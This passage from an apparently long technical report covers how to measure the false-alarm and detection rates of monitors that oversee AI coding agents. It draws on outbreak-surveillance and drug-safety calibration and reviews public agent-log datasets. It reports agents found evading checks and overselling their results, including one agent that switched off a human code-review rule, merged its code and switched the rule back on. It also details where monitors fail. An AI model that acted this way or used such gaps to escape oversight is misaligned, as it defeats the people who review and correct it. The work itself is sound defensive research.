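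To check for false alarms, the team ran ERNIE on notes from July 2022, a month with no reported outbreaks, and found no clusters. If false clusters appear at random, one month without any is compatible with a true rate of up to three a month. In the busier period before the first confirmed Dutch case of COVID-19, ERNIE found 32 clusters in real notes alone. One contained eight patients with symptoms that Homburg and colleagues link to COVID-19, but health officials at the time would have had to pick it out from the other 31.

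### Drugs that should show no effect

Drug-safety researchers search insurance claims and medical records for side effects. A false alarm in this work is a statistically significant link between a drug and an illness it doesn't cause. Researchers measure how often this happens using negative controls, which are pairs of a drug and an outcome that they believe have no causal link.

In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) repeated three published study designs and applied each to dozens of negative controls. As controls, they chose drugs whose official labels did not mention the outcome, and they checked a reference book and the medical literature for evidence of a link. The study was part of a research programme called the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP).

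A test at the usual 5% level should find a significant effect for about 5% of the negative controls. The actual numbers were far higher:

| Study design | Typical estimate when the true ratio is 1 | Significant before calibration | Significant after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort (compares people who took the drug with people who didn't) | 0.95 | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 |
| Case–control (compares earlier drug use in people with and without the illness) | 2.5 | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 |
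| Self-controlled (compares each patient's time on and off the drug) | 2.2 | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 |

The last column shows the effect of empirical calibration, which uses the spread of estimates on negative controls to correct the test. Let y be the logarithm of a study's estimated ratio and τ its standard error. The ordinary test statistic is

z = y / τ,

which assumes that random error is the only reason an ineffective drug would give an estimate other than zero. Schuemie and colleagues assume that each study also has a bias, and that these biases follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They estimate μ and σ from the negative controls and replace the statistic with

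z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + τ²).

One example is sertraline, an antidepressant that might cause bleeding in the stomach or upper gut. The case–control study gave an odds ratio of 2.2, so y is 0.79 and τ is about 0.07. The ordinary z is about 11 (p < 0.001), which would be overwhelming evidence of harm on its own. But for this design μ is 0.90 and σ is 0.35, so the calibrated z is about −0.3 (p = 0.71). Sertraline's estimate was slightly lower than that of a typical drug that doesn't cause bleeding.

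This shows only that the design can't distinguish sertraline from harmless drugs, not that sertraline is safe. A larger database wouldn't help much, because adding patients reduces τ but not σ. The link between the tuberculosis drug isoniazid and liver injury stayed significant after calibration (p = 0.01).

Calibration works only if the negative controls have the kinds of bias that the drug under study might have. Schuemie and colleagues give the last digit of a person's zip code as a bad control. It causes no illness but also has no bias, so it would make any study look accurate. Some of their own controls were ulcer treatments, which people with bleeding are especially likely to take. Removing these and two anaemia drugs reduced the average bias of the case–control design only from 0.90 to 0.76.

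The method is still in use. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (2026), 10 of 22 negative controls were significant before calibration and none were afterwards. None of the associations between documented stress and the eight skin diseases studied remained significant either.

### Adding a known effect

Negative controls show how a method behaves when there is no effect. Researchers also need positive controls, in which the effect is real and its size is known. Good ones are scarce, partly because doctors who know that a drug is dangerous take steps to prevent the harm.

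Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018) therefore made synthetic positive controls in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*. One of their negative controls was ingrowing toenails in people taking dabigatran or warfarin, two drugs that prevent blood clots. If the records show n ingrowing nails during dabigatran treatment, adding another n raises the true relative risk from 1 to 2. They also made controls with relative risks of 1.5 and 4.

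A model predicted each patient's risk of the nail problem from recorded features, such as sex and earlier fungal infections, and patients with a higher risk were more likely to be given an added case. The added cases were therefore linked to age, illness and other drugs in a similar way to the real ones, so a method had to deal with the same recorded confounding.

The team then repeated four published studies and checked how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. The table compares a case–control study of antidepressants with a study of dabigatran that matched each patient to a similar one taking warfarin.

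| True relative risk | Case–control, before | Case–control, after | Matched cohort, before | Matched cohort, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 96% | 88% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 94% | 88% | 96% |
| 2 | 12% | 100% | 88% | 96% |
| 4 | 6% | 91% | 84% | 96% |

Coverage also stayed close to 95% when the researchers tested each control with a calibration based only on the others. Calibration can't make up for a poor design, though. One of the other studies didn't adjust for differences between patients, and calibration widened its interval so much that it was little use for judging the drug, while the matched study's interval hardly changed.

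An easier approach is to leave the records unchanged and shift the estimates. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* (2026) did this for 160 negative controls. The approach assumes that a method's error is the same for every effect size. The toenail example suggests that this is only roughly true. In the study with no adjustment, the estimate was 11% too low at a relative risk of 1 and 17.5% too low at a relative risk of 4.

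### Objections and replies

The real background may already contain outbreaks. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats historical counts as pure noise, which is a safe assumption for biological attacks but not for influenza. The test counts a correct alarm about a real epidemic as false, so the tester may set the threshold too high. Jackson and colleagues reported an "alert rate" instead of a false-positive rate because they couldn't know which alerts were false. That term is more accurate, but the unknown outbreaks still affect the threshold, as undetected misbehaviour would in real agents' logs.

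Synthetic positive controls share a weakness with Franklin and colleagues' plasmodes. Unrecorded confounders, such as frailty, affect the real cases but not the added ones. At a relative risk of 4, about three quarters of the cases among people taking the drug are artificial. Schuemie and colleagues accept that calibration may therefore underestimate the error, but argue that correcting for part of it is better than ignoring all of it.

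Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022) tested this in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, using simulated patients with known biases. Calibration made the intervals contain the true effect more often in most scenarios, and helped most with unrecorded confounding. But it did not consistently move the estimates closer to the truth, and it helped much less when the negative controls lacked the bias that affected the outcome of interest. These results support the reply if researchers choose the controls well. *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) also criticises the method for assuming that the biases are normally distributed and that researchers can estimate their mean and variance correctly.

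Injected outbreaks can also be too regular, since real epidemics rarely add exactly 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 patients. Jackson and colleagues used the curves of past outbreaks, including an accidental anthrax release in the Soviet Union in 1979, and assigned patients to days at random. *Building test data from real outbreaks for evaluating detection algorithms* (Texier, Jackson and colleagues, 2017) rescales historical outbreaks to the required size and length, then resamples them to add variation.

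Another solution is to copy real patient records from one period into another. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* (2024) reports a test that added 2,787 emergency cases from September 2014 to the data for March 2015. The system signalled an outbreak by the second day, when only 152 of the copied patients had arrived, and gave no signal in March without them. The symptoms and the pattern of arrivals were real, but the system had already detected an unusual outbreak in September, so the copied patients came from an outbreak it was known to be able to find.

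These solutions don't help much with a disease whose behaviour nobody understands yet. *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series to evaluate early warning systems* (2025) says simulation suits infections with consistent patterns but finds no similar option for COVID-19. The paper instead uses several algorithms to label outbreaks in the real data, which avoids artificial outbreak shapes but makes the labels less certain.

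Injected signals can also bypass part of the system. Mandl and colleagues added visits directly to the daily counts, so their tests could not detect errors in sorting patients by symptom. Homburg and colleagues added written notes, which had to pass through every stage of ERNIE.

### Practices that tests of monitors can borrow

Three of these practices would suit a test of agent monitors. The first is to use real work as the background, because it contains patterns that a designer might not think to simulate, like the weekly cycles in Seattle. The second is to insert misbehaviour that ranges from barely noticeable to blatant, while holding the false-alarm rate fixed. This produces a curve showing where the monitor starts to fail, instead of a single true-positive rate that depends on how obvious the chosen attacks were. The third is to calibrate the monitor on sessions that people have confirmed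 to be harmless, but that look suspicious as often as ordinary work does and for the same reasons. Trivial sessions would be like the last digit of a zip code, because the monitor would raise few false alarms on them and the tester would learn almost nothing about how many to expect in deployment.

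## Logged agent traces as a source of harmless behaviour

Jackson and colleagues could test outbreak detectors on real counts because hospitals already collected them. Companies also collect logs of their AI agents but rarely share them. In 2026, researchers began to publish large collections of real coding sessions, and at least one team turned one into a test for monitors. The logs have much of the variety that synthetic harmless examples lack, but they come from unusual groups of users and contain some misbehaviour.

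### Sessions that developers chose to share

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathers sessions recorded by Entire.io, a tool that logs a coding agent's work and links it to each commit (a saved set of changes to the code). Developers install the tool themselves, and it stores the records on a separate branch of their repository. The researchers search the code-hosting site GitHub for public repositories that have such a branch and keep only those whose licences allow redistribution. They download the records and sort them into prompts, replies, tool calls and results.

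The first release of *SWE-chat*, in April 2026, contained about 6,000 sessions, with 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls. Agents wrote nearly all the committed code in 41% of the sessions, and people wrote all of it in 23%. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in 44% of turns. By contrast, the users in Pramod and colleagues' decomposition traces never react to the agent.

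By September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and included 2 million tool calls. The most common specific request was to explain existing code, which made up 18% of prompts. When Baumann and colleagues grouped the English prompts by topic, 52% fitted none of the 20 groups. More than 45% of the tool calls were shell commands, which can delete files or contact other computers. Half of the turns in Claude Code took about 20 seconds or less, but one in a thousand took 55 minutes or more.

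The pushback figures are approximate because a language model labelled the prompts. On 100 prompts that people had also labelled, the model used for the September release was right 79% of the time about whether the user was pushing back.

The sessions also come from early adopters who work in public, so they are not a random sample of agent work. About 16% come from Entire.io's own repository. The dataset also omits sessions where the developer abandoned the agent's work without committing anything. Those sessions probably contain more failed commands and strange detours than average, so a monitor's FPR on the remaining sessions may be lower than its FPR across all sessions.

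### A sample for studying false alarms

*SWE-BENIGN* (2026) is a set of 4,000 tool calls from the first release of SWE-chat. It was built in August to study monitors that check one action at a time. A script reconstructs the conversation before each call, so different monitors can judge the same action in the same context. The table shows how the sample was selected.

| Stage | Tool calls |
|---|---|
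| Pool from 4,704 usable Claude Code sessions | 287,882 |
| Calls made in one permission mode, without duplicates | 95,748 |
| First random draw | 6,000 |
| Left after removing very long cases | 5,877 |
| Final random sample | 4,000 |
| Calls that a monitor's language model would review | 2,110 |

The second row gives the sampling frame, the list of calls from which the builders drew. It contains only calls from the mode in which Claude Code acts without asking the user for permission. The monitor they were studying is the only safeguard in this mode, while in other modes a person decides on some or all calls. The choice of mode matters because the monitor's block rate differed by a factor of 1.8 between modes, even after the builders adjusted for session length.

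Sessions were excluded only for technical faults, such as missing tool results, and never for being dull, short or long. Every eligible call below the length limit had the same chance of selection. These rules avoid the bias that arises when testbed builders keep only tidy or unsuspicious traces.

The sample of 4,000 calls contains 2,051 shell commands, 1,008 file reads, 845 edits and 96 file writes. Auto mode doesn't review reads or changes to files inside the project, so its language model reviews only 2,110 calls, made up of the 2,051 shell commands and 59 others. A monitor that blocked 21 calls would therefore block 0.5% of all calls, or 1.0% of reviewed calls. Anthropic's 0.4% figure is also unclear about which denominator it uses.

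The builders removed cases longer than 650,000 tokens so that every monitor could process every case. In the source data, the monitor blocked 2.2% of calls above this limit and 1.2% of calls below it, so the cap lowers the measured block rate. The builders estimate the bias at 0.066 percentage points. If the cap removes only 2% of calls, as it did in the random draw, these block rates imply a bias of about 0.02 points. Both estimates are small, but the cap could make a monitor that fails mainly on long inputs, like one of the Gemini probes, look much better.

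Reconstructing what a monitor would have seen is also hard. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code replaces the earlier part with a summary. An earlier version of SWE-BENIGN ignored the summaries and restored the full history, which raised the median length of the affected cases from about 75,000 tokens to 318,000. The length cap then rejected cases that had fit within it in live use. The current version still differs from live use in 16% of cases, because the agent issued several calls at once and the reconstruction leaves out the later ones.

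Redaction creates another difference. SWE-chat replaces passwords and other secrets with markers, and 57.9% of the sampled calls have a marker somewhere in the preceding conversation. *SWE-BENIGN* reports that monitors have reasoned about the markers themselves, which wouldn't happen in deployment. It also excludes calls with a marker in their own input, about 2% of the sampling frame. Many of these calls probably used a password or key legitimately. Such use is a likely cause of false alarms, so the exclusion may have removed some of the most useful cases.

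The sample covers only four tools, one agent and one permission mode, with a limit on length and an unrepresentative group of users, so its builders warn that a monitor's block rate on it is not the monitor's false-positive rate in deployment. They recommend using the sample to compare monitors on identical cases and to collect false alarms for study. Nobody has labelled the calls, so "benign" in the dataset's name is an assumption.

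### A few dozen heavy users

The 4,000 calls come from 986 sessions but only 61 users, an average of about 65.6 calls per user. One person's calls tend to resemble each other, so they need the same correction as repeated runs of one task. If the correlation within a user is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 64.6 × 0.02, or about 2.3, and the effective sample size is about 1,750. If the correlation is 0.05, the effective sample size is about 950. Both correlations are assumptions, since the builders haven't published an estimate.

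Even these figures are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that every user contributes equally. In the sampling frame, one user made 18.9% of the calls, the top five made 51.0% and the top ten made 67.1%. For unequal clusters, a common approximation replaces the average cluster size with

Σ mᵢ² / Σ mᵢ,

where mᵢ is the number of calls from user i. This average gives heavy users more weight. If the sample has the same shares as the frame, it comes to at least 275 calls, even though the ordinary average is 66.

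| Correlation within a user | Effective size, equal shares | Effective size, actual shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.02 | about 1,750 | about 620 |
| 0.05 | about 950 | about 270 |

At a correlation of 0.05, the estimated FPR of a monitor with a true FPR of 1% would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.16 if the calls were independent. Drawing more calls from the same people would hardly help, because even millions of calls with these shares would have an effective sample size of only about 290, so a better estimate needs more users.

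A cluster bootstrap avoids the need to guess the correlation. It repeatedly resamples whole users instead of single calls and records how much the result varies. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), a study of 559 SWE-chat sessions, uses cluster bootstraps for its main intervals and, only for reference, also gives intervals that assume independence. But bootstrap intervals are unreliable with so few heavy users.

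### Misbehaviour in supposedly harmless logs

If a share c of the supposedly harmless cases contains misbehaviour, then

measured FPR = (1 − c) × FPR + c × TPR,

where the TPR is the monitor's rate on that misbehaviour. Suppose c is 0.1%, the true FPR is 0.4% and the TPR is 80%. The measured FPR is then 0.48%, a fifth too high. The same contamination does far more damage to a stricter monitor. If the true FPR were 0.01%, the measured one would be 0.09%, or nine times as high.

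Real logs contain misbehaviour. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI research group Transluce searched SWE-chat for agents that evaded a check on their work (monitor evasion) or misled users about their success (overselling). It found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788. In one session, an agent switched off the rule requiring a person to review its code, merged the code into the main branch and then switched the rule back on.

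A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged the sessions using detailed written rules, and a second model argued against each severe finding. While refining the rules, the researchers reviewed cases where the two models disagreed. They counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone proved it and looked for only two kinds of misbehaviour, so the true total could be higher.

Misbehaviour in traces treated as harmless can raise the measured FPR much more for a monitor that judges whole sessions than for one that judges single calls. If 1.9% of sessions contained misbehaviour, a monitor with a TPR of 80% and a true FPR of 0.4% per session would have a measured FPR of 1.9%, and about four fifths of its apparent false alarms would be correct detections. If each of those sessions contained one bad call among 60, roughly the average number of calls in the first release, a monitor with the same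 TPR and a true FPR of 0.4% per call would have a measured FPR of only 0.43%.

Contamination also varies between sources. Transluce found no severe monitor evasion in its own coding sessions and a 0.1% rate of severe overselling. In SWE-chat, one user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for the agent to break. An estimate of c from one log therefore can't correct the FPR measured on another.

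Other tests also contain mislabelled cases. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a record labelled benign that contained a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls. The detector flagged it, and this was counted as an error. In *ADR* (2026), an account of a monitor deployed in a company, analysts reviewed the alerts and judged 49% to be false. Another 34% were real problems, and 17% were real attacks without malicious intent, mostly by the company's own security testers. Treating all the logged activity as harmless would have roughly doubled the false alarm count.

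### Why removing flagged cases doesn't help

Researchers can screen the logs by discarding everything a monitor flags, but this biases the measured FPR. If they screen with the same monitor they want to test, its measured FPR will be zero whatever its true FPR is. Screening with a different monitor is better but still biased, as with the MonitoringBench supplement.

Suppose a log has a million calls, 1,000 of which are misbehaviour. The monitor under test has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.4%, so it raises about 800 correct alarms and 4,000 false ones. Before the test, a second monitor with the same error rates screens the log and removes about 800 bad calls and 4,000 harmless ones. If the first monitor would also have flagged 60% of those harmless calls, 2,400 of its 4,000 false alarms disappear. When every remaining call is counted as harmless, the measured FPR is about 0.18%, less than half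 the true rate. Without screening, it would be 0.48%, which is closer to the true 0.4%.

### Correcting the estimate with a small audit

A better approach is to keep every case and have people check some of the alarms. Only the alarms need checking, because

FPR = (number of alarms × share of alarms that are false) / number of harmless cases.

When misbehaviour is rare, almost all logged calls are harmless and belong in the denominator of the false positive rate (FPR). If 1,000 of a million calls are misbehaviour, dividing by a million instead of 999,000 changes the FPR by only 0.1%. Misbehaviour that the monitor missed therefore hardly affects the measured FPR, although it would matter a great deal for measuring the true positive rate (TPR).

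People can't easily check all 4,800 alarms in the example, but a language model can label them cheaply and people can check a random sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare ways of combining the two kinds of label. One of them, prediction-powered inference, takes the average of the model's labels and subtracts the model's average error on the cases that people also labelled:

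estimate = average model label − average (model label − human label).

A label is 1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct one. Suppose people label 200 of the alarms and the model labels all 4,800. Of the 4,600 that people didn't see, the model labels 78% as false alarms. Of the 200 that people labelled, the model labels 160 as false alarms and people label 170. The model's average error is therefore −5 percentage points, and subtracting it from 78% gives a corrected estimate of 83%. That makes about 3,980 false alarms, or an FPR of 0.40%.

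The human labels alone would have given 85%, which is also a fair estimate but less precise. If the model made only those ten mistakes in the sample, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points with the model's labels and 2.5 without them. The combined estimate is as precise as one from about 460 human labels alone. A poor model adds more noise than it removes, so Chen and colleagues also describe a version that gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative.

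The correction depends on people labelling a random sample. If they check only the most alarming cases, or only those where the model's confidence was low, the model's average error on these cases won't match its error on the rest. The standard errors above also assume that the alarms are independent, so if a few heavy users dominate the log, the audit needs to cover many users.

An older alternative, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the labelling model's own error rates. It can estimate the share of misbehaviour in a whole log as

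c = (p − f) / (s − f),

where p is the share of cases that the model labels as misbehaviour, f is its FPR and s is its TPR. This is fragile when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the true c is 0.1%, s is 80% and f is 1%, so p is about 1.08%. If an audit puts f at 1.1% instead, the formula gives a c of −0.03%, which is impossible.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that small errors in the estimated error rates have larger effects when the denominator, s − f, is small. Those rates can also change with the model being judged. When one language model graded answers to biology questions, s − f was 0.18 for answers from one model and 0.53 for answers from another. An audit of the labels for one agent's logs may therefore not be valid for another agent's logs.

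Human labels also contain errors. Two SWE-chat researchers independently labelled 90 prompts and agreed on the type of pushback in 89%. Judging whether a user authorised an action may be harder, because the answer can depend on an earlier conversation or a company policy that isn't in the log. If reviewers reasonably disagree about many of the alarms, the FPR has no single correct value, and the audit should report the range of FPRs that their labels produce.

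### Consent, redaction and access

The developers whose sessions appear in SWE-chat agreed to publish them, but a session can also contain information about colleagues and customers who didn't agree. Baumann and colleagues therefore use automatic tools to remove names, email addresses, phone numbers and credentials before each release. According to SALT-NLP's *Dataset Card for SWE-chat*, which describes the first release, personal information was removed from user prompts and the agent's replies. The card doesn't list tool calls or their results, which contain much of a coding session's text.

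In SWE-BENIGN, 99.9% of the rows still contain a folder path with a real username, and 3.5% contain an email address. The published dataset has pointers to the conversations instead of their text, so anyone who wants to rebuild the conversations needs access to SWE-chat, which requires accepting its terms.

Stricter cleaning can make logs useless for testing monitors. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released about 4,300 sessions, with 430,000 tool calls, from their own daily use of Claude Code and Codex. They wanted to study computing costs, and the public version leaves out the prompts, the tool inputs and the agent's output, so a monitor has almost nothing to judge.

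Choosing only sessions that are safe to publish introduces a different bias. *RealClawBench* (2026) turned real sessions with the OpenClaw agent into benchmark tasks. It kept a session only if the user's intent could be recovered, the files rebuilt, the result checked automatically and the content released safely. These criteria probably exclude many of the vague requests and sensitive operations on which monitors make mistakes.

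Donation gives users more control over what they share. Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* asks developers to contribute sessions from public, openly licensed projects. The project's software removes file paths, usernames and secrets on the donor's computer, and the donor reviews the rest before sending it. People may be reluctant to donate sessions that embarrass them, so donated traces could also include too few messy sessions.

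The remaining option is to run the monitor where the logs are already stored. Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from 3.2 million users inside Microsoft and published only aggregate results. A company could measure a monitor's FPR in the same way, using unredacted logs from the people it will monitor. It could also run the monitor on redacted copies to measure how much redaction changes the FPR. Outsiders would have to trust the company's labels unless it let an independent reviewer audit a random sample of the alarms.

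### Other public logs

Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) built the largest public collection, described in *AgentLogs*, without relying on volunteers. They downloaded 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agent service, which shows the logs of agents working on public repositories. The sessions come from 40,565 repositories and contain 28.5 million tool calls, along with the prompts, the agent's reasoning and the results. The collection includes sessions that ended in an error and sessions whose work the developers rejected, which SWE-chat tends to miss.

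The dataset is limited because nearly all its sessions come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot, which runs in a fresh sandbox each time. It has fewer opportunities to touch personal files or running services than an agent on a developer's own computer, so a monitor's false positive rate could be much lower on these sessions than on that agent's work. Developers also didn't opt in to the dataset. Richards and colleagues point out that the logs were already public and that GitHub's policies allow people to collect them, but neither means that the developers agreed to take part in research.

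Even a log from many repositories can contain near-copies. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) covers 7,581 pull requests (proposed code changes) by Copilot. A close reading of 20 of them showed that developers often give Copilot the same problem several times to explore different solutions.

Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from SWE-chat and found the other 14,789 in chat histories that developers had saved in public repositories with a tool called SpecStory.

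| Collection | Sessions | Source | Main limitation for testing monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 | Developers who installed a recording tool | Early adopters; abandoned sessions often missing |
| Tang and colleagues, SpecStory part | 14,789 | Chat histories saved in public repositories | Only users of one export tool |
| Richards and colleagues | 635,886 | GitHub's public cloud agent logs | Nearly all from one agent in a sandbox |
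| Zhu and colleagues | About 4,300 | The researchers' own work | Prompts, tool inputs and agent output removed |

All four collections consist of coding sessions. They can't provide a benign class for agents that answer customers, pay bills or manage email.

### How quickly logs go out of date

SWE-chat changed considerably in five months. Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% in the April release to 69% in September, and developers kept 59% of agent-written code, up from 44%. The agent wrote nearly all the committed code in under 20% of sessions in February, but in over 50% in the most recent months. Some of these changes may come from new users rather than existing users changing their habits, but either would alter the mix of harmless work and so a monitor's FPR.

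The labels can also change between releases. Users pushed back or interrupted in 44% of turns in the first release and about 50% in the second. But the first release divided pushback into six types and the second into three, so part of the increase may come from the new definitions.

SWE-BENIGN avoids this by using a fixed version of the first release. Researchers can repeat a test exactly, but the sample gets older every month. Even with fixed logs, the monitor's input can change. A newer version of the software that prepares the conversations includes more of the agent's file reads, which made the text 15% to 33% longer in four of the software's eight formats.

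A company can keep its estimate current by repeating the audit on new logs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction-powered inference to do this continuously. At each step, people label a small random sample and a model labels a larger one. The method combines both sets of labels to calculate a lower limit on the system's average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when this lower limit exceeds an upper limit on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The calculation accounts for repeated checks, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set level.

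Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification, language models and telecommunications, but not on agent monitors. The method can also be slow to detect a sudden change because it averages over the whole period since deployment. If a monitor's FPR were 0.4% for ten weeks and a new agent then doubled it to 0.8%, the average five weeks later would be only 0.53%. A company that replaces its agent should therefore start a new audit immediately.

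## Designing a testbed from logged traces

An audit of logged sessions can measure a monitor's FPR but not its TPR, because reviewers don't know how much misbehaviour the monitor missed. Inserting known misbehaviour into some of the sessions would make it possible to measure the TPR too. The design below is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but no published test of a monitor appears to combine them. The closest is Apollo Research's test for Anthropic, which put synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, but Anthropic published only the miss rate.

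### From logs to scores

The design is a plasmode in which logged traces take the place of patients' records and the inserted misbehaviour is the known truth. It has eight steps:

1. Name the deployment population and the unit that the monitor scores. The population might be every session of one company's coding agent over three months. The unit is a tool call if the monitor blocks actions, and usually a session if it alerts reviewers.
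2. Sample the logs by user and type of task. Rare types need extra cases, so the tester records each session's chance of selection and later uses weights to restore the real mix.
3. Split the sample by user. Half of the users supply the calibration set and the other half supply the test set.
4. Keep a random part of the test set untouched. The FPR comes from these negatives alone.
5. Draw host traces at random from the rest of the test set. A host trace is a real logged trace into which the tester inserts a known misbehaviour.
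6. Insert misbehaviour of graded severity into some hosts and harmless actions into others.
7. Score every trace, using the threshold from the calibration set.
8. Resample the users in both halves many times, and recalculate the threshold and the rates each time. The monitor doesn't have to run again, because the scores stay the same.

Duplicate records can undermine the split by user. When a developer resumes a Claude Code session, the new file repeats the earlier records. *SWE-BENIGN* found the same tool call in as many as five files and merged the copies before sampling. Colleagues on one project also share files and instructions, so the tester should put their traces in the same half.

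The hosts have to be chosen at random for a similar reason. If they were mostly long infrastructure sessions and the untouched negatives were mostly short edits, a monitor could tell them apart by session type alone.

The inserted misbehaviour could range from a small, reversible step outside the request to an irreversible action that the user had ruled out. The tester should vary the harm and visibility of these actions independently. Otherwise the most harmful actions may also be the easiest to spot, and the monitor will seem to be best at catching serious misbehaviour.

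### Editing a recorded trace

Inserting misbehaviour into a logged trace is the hard step, because later steps may contradict it. Suppose the tester edits a 40-step session so that at step 12 the agent deletes a folder the user never mentioned. At step 20 the recorded trace still lists the folder, and at step 31 a test reads a file from it. A monitor might flag the session because of the contradiction, which would inflate the TPR. It might also treat the deletion as failed and not flag the session, which would lower the TPR.

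This problem does not arise if the monitor judges each action before it runs, as Claude Code's does, because the trace then ends at the action under review and has no later results to contradict the inserted action. The tester can cut the host trace at a random step, add the misbehaviour as the next action and cut the untouched negatives in the same way. This takes little work and needs only the log. The remaining weakness is that the earlier steps do not lead up to the misbehaviour, whereas a real agent may drift towards it over several steps.

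A monitor that reads whole sessions also needs the steps that follow a changed one, and a language model can write them. For *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 34,436 successful traces from an existing collection, changed a step in each and had a model continue from there in keeping with the change. This worked for 92.2% of the traces. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

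The labels are therefore good, but the team paired each altered trace with its untouched original, so a trace was anomalous exactly when it had a model-written ending. A detector trained on these pairs could score well by recognising the model's writing. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) has the same weakness because it used GPT-5 to add one to three invalid steps to good traces and compared the results with the originals.

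### Re-running the agent

Alternatively, the tester can restore the files and services to their state just before step 12, carry out the misbehaviour in an isolated copy and let the agent continue. The deletion really happens, so later results reflect it. But this requires the whole environment, which a log seldom contains.

Even benchmark runs, which come with a ready-made environment, don't always replay. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 80 of 111 traces from SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, replayed exactly. In the others, the first mismatch came at a median of step 26, usually because a command printed something that changes from run to run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* uses a looser standard and reports that 198 of 203 replayed coding traces got the same benchmark test result as the originals.

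In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the record. Resetting the random-number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most of the original mismatches were trivial, since 25 of the 29 began with a difference in the text about when a login expired.

Long traces and traces with repeated logins fail to replay more often than others. Under the declared settings, 38 of the 47 AppWorld runs with fewer than 20 steps matched on replay, but only 4 of the 24 longer runs did. Of the runs with repeated logins, 1 in 30 matched. Long sessions and sessions with credentials are also likely sources of false alarms, so dropping them from the untouched negatives would lower the measured false positive rate. The tester should therefore require a successful replay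 only for the host traces.

A matching replay can also hide differences. Liu and Lu reconstructed one run in two ways, with identical printed outputs and database contents. One version reused a single login token throughout, while the other created 20. They then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. The attempt failed in the version with one token and succeeded in the version with 20. An inserted misbehaviour is also an added program, so its effects could depend on details that the replay check never examined.

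*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) recommends reporting every attempted restoration, including those that aborted. It also describes testing the check on restored states by making 45 small changes to those states, all of which the check detected. Such a test can't reveal anything missing from the saved state.

Real logs also involve outside services, which may have changed since the logs were recorded. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a case where Wikipedia answered the original request normally but rejected the replayed one because it had received too many requests. Files and software are easier to recover. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a method that rebuilds the environment of a real coding session from its trace, then replays the session and compares each tool result with the recorded one. The method keeps the starting state separate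 from the current state, so a package that the agent installed halfway through the session isn't there when the replay starts.

The agent can also complicate the test, because it finds an action in its history that it didn't choose and may undo it or tell the user about it. The tester should keep these runs and label them, because the misbehaviour still took place. *Aegis* (2025), a method for producing faulty traces, keeps a run only if the replaced action makes the task fail. That makes sense for studying failures, but a monitor also has to catch misbehaviour that does no damage.

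Re-runs are also noisy. *VERSE* (2026), which improves the software around an agent, reports that half of the changes in whether the agent solved a task did not recur on a second run. The tester may therefore want several continuations of each host, but should count each host's continuations as one cluster.

### Simulating the tool results

OpenAI has tried a compromise in which a real agent continues the logged session and a language model supplies the tool results. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied it to about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. To predict how a new model would behave, they kept the start of each session and had the new model produce the final turn. They simulated the tool results because running an untested model on live systems could have caused the harm they were trying to predict.

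The simulating model had four aids: the original trace, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. To test the simulation's realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated version of a final turn and asked which was real. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

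This is the best evidence that a tester can continue real agent sessions convincingly without restoring everything. But Williams and colleagues only used sessions for which they had the complete code, and inserted no misbehaviour. Past tool results are also less useful when the agent does something that nobody at the company has done before.

| Method | Tool results after the insertion | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
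|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one step, keep the rest | Recorded | The log | Later results may contradict the edit |
| Edit and cut | None | The log | Suits only monitors that judge one action at a time |
| Edit, with a model writing the rest | Invented | The log and a language model | The writing may give the edit away |
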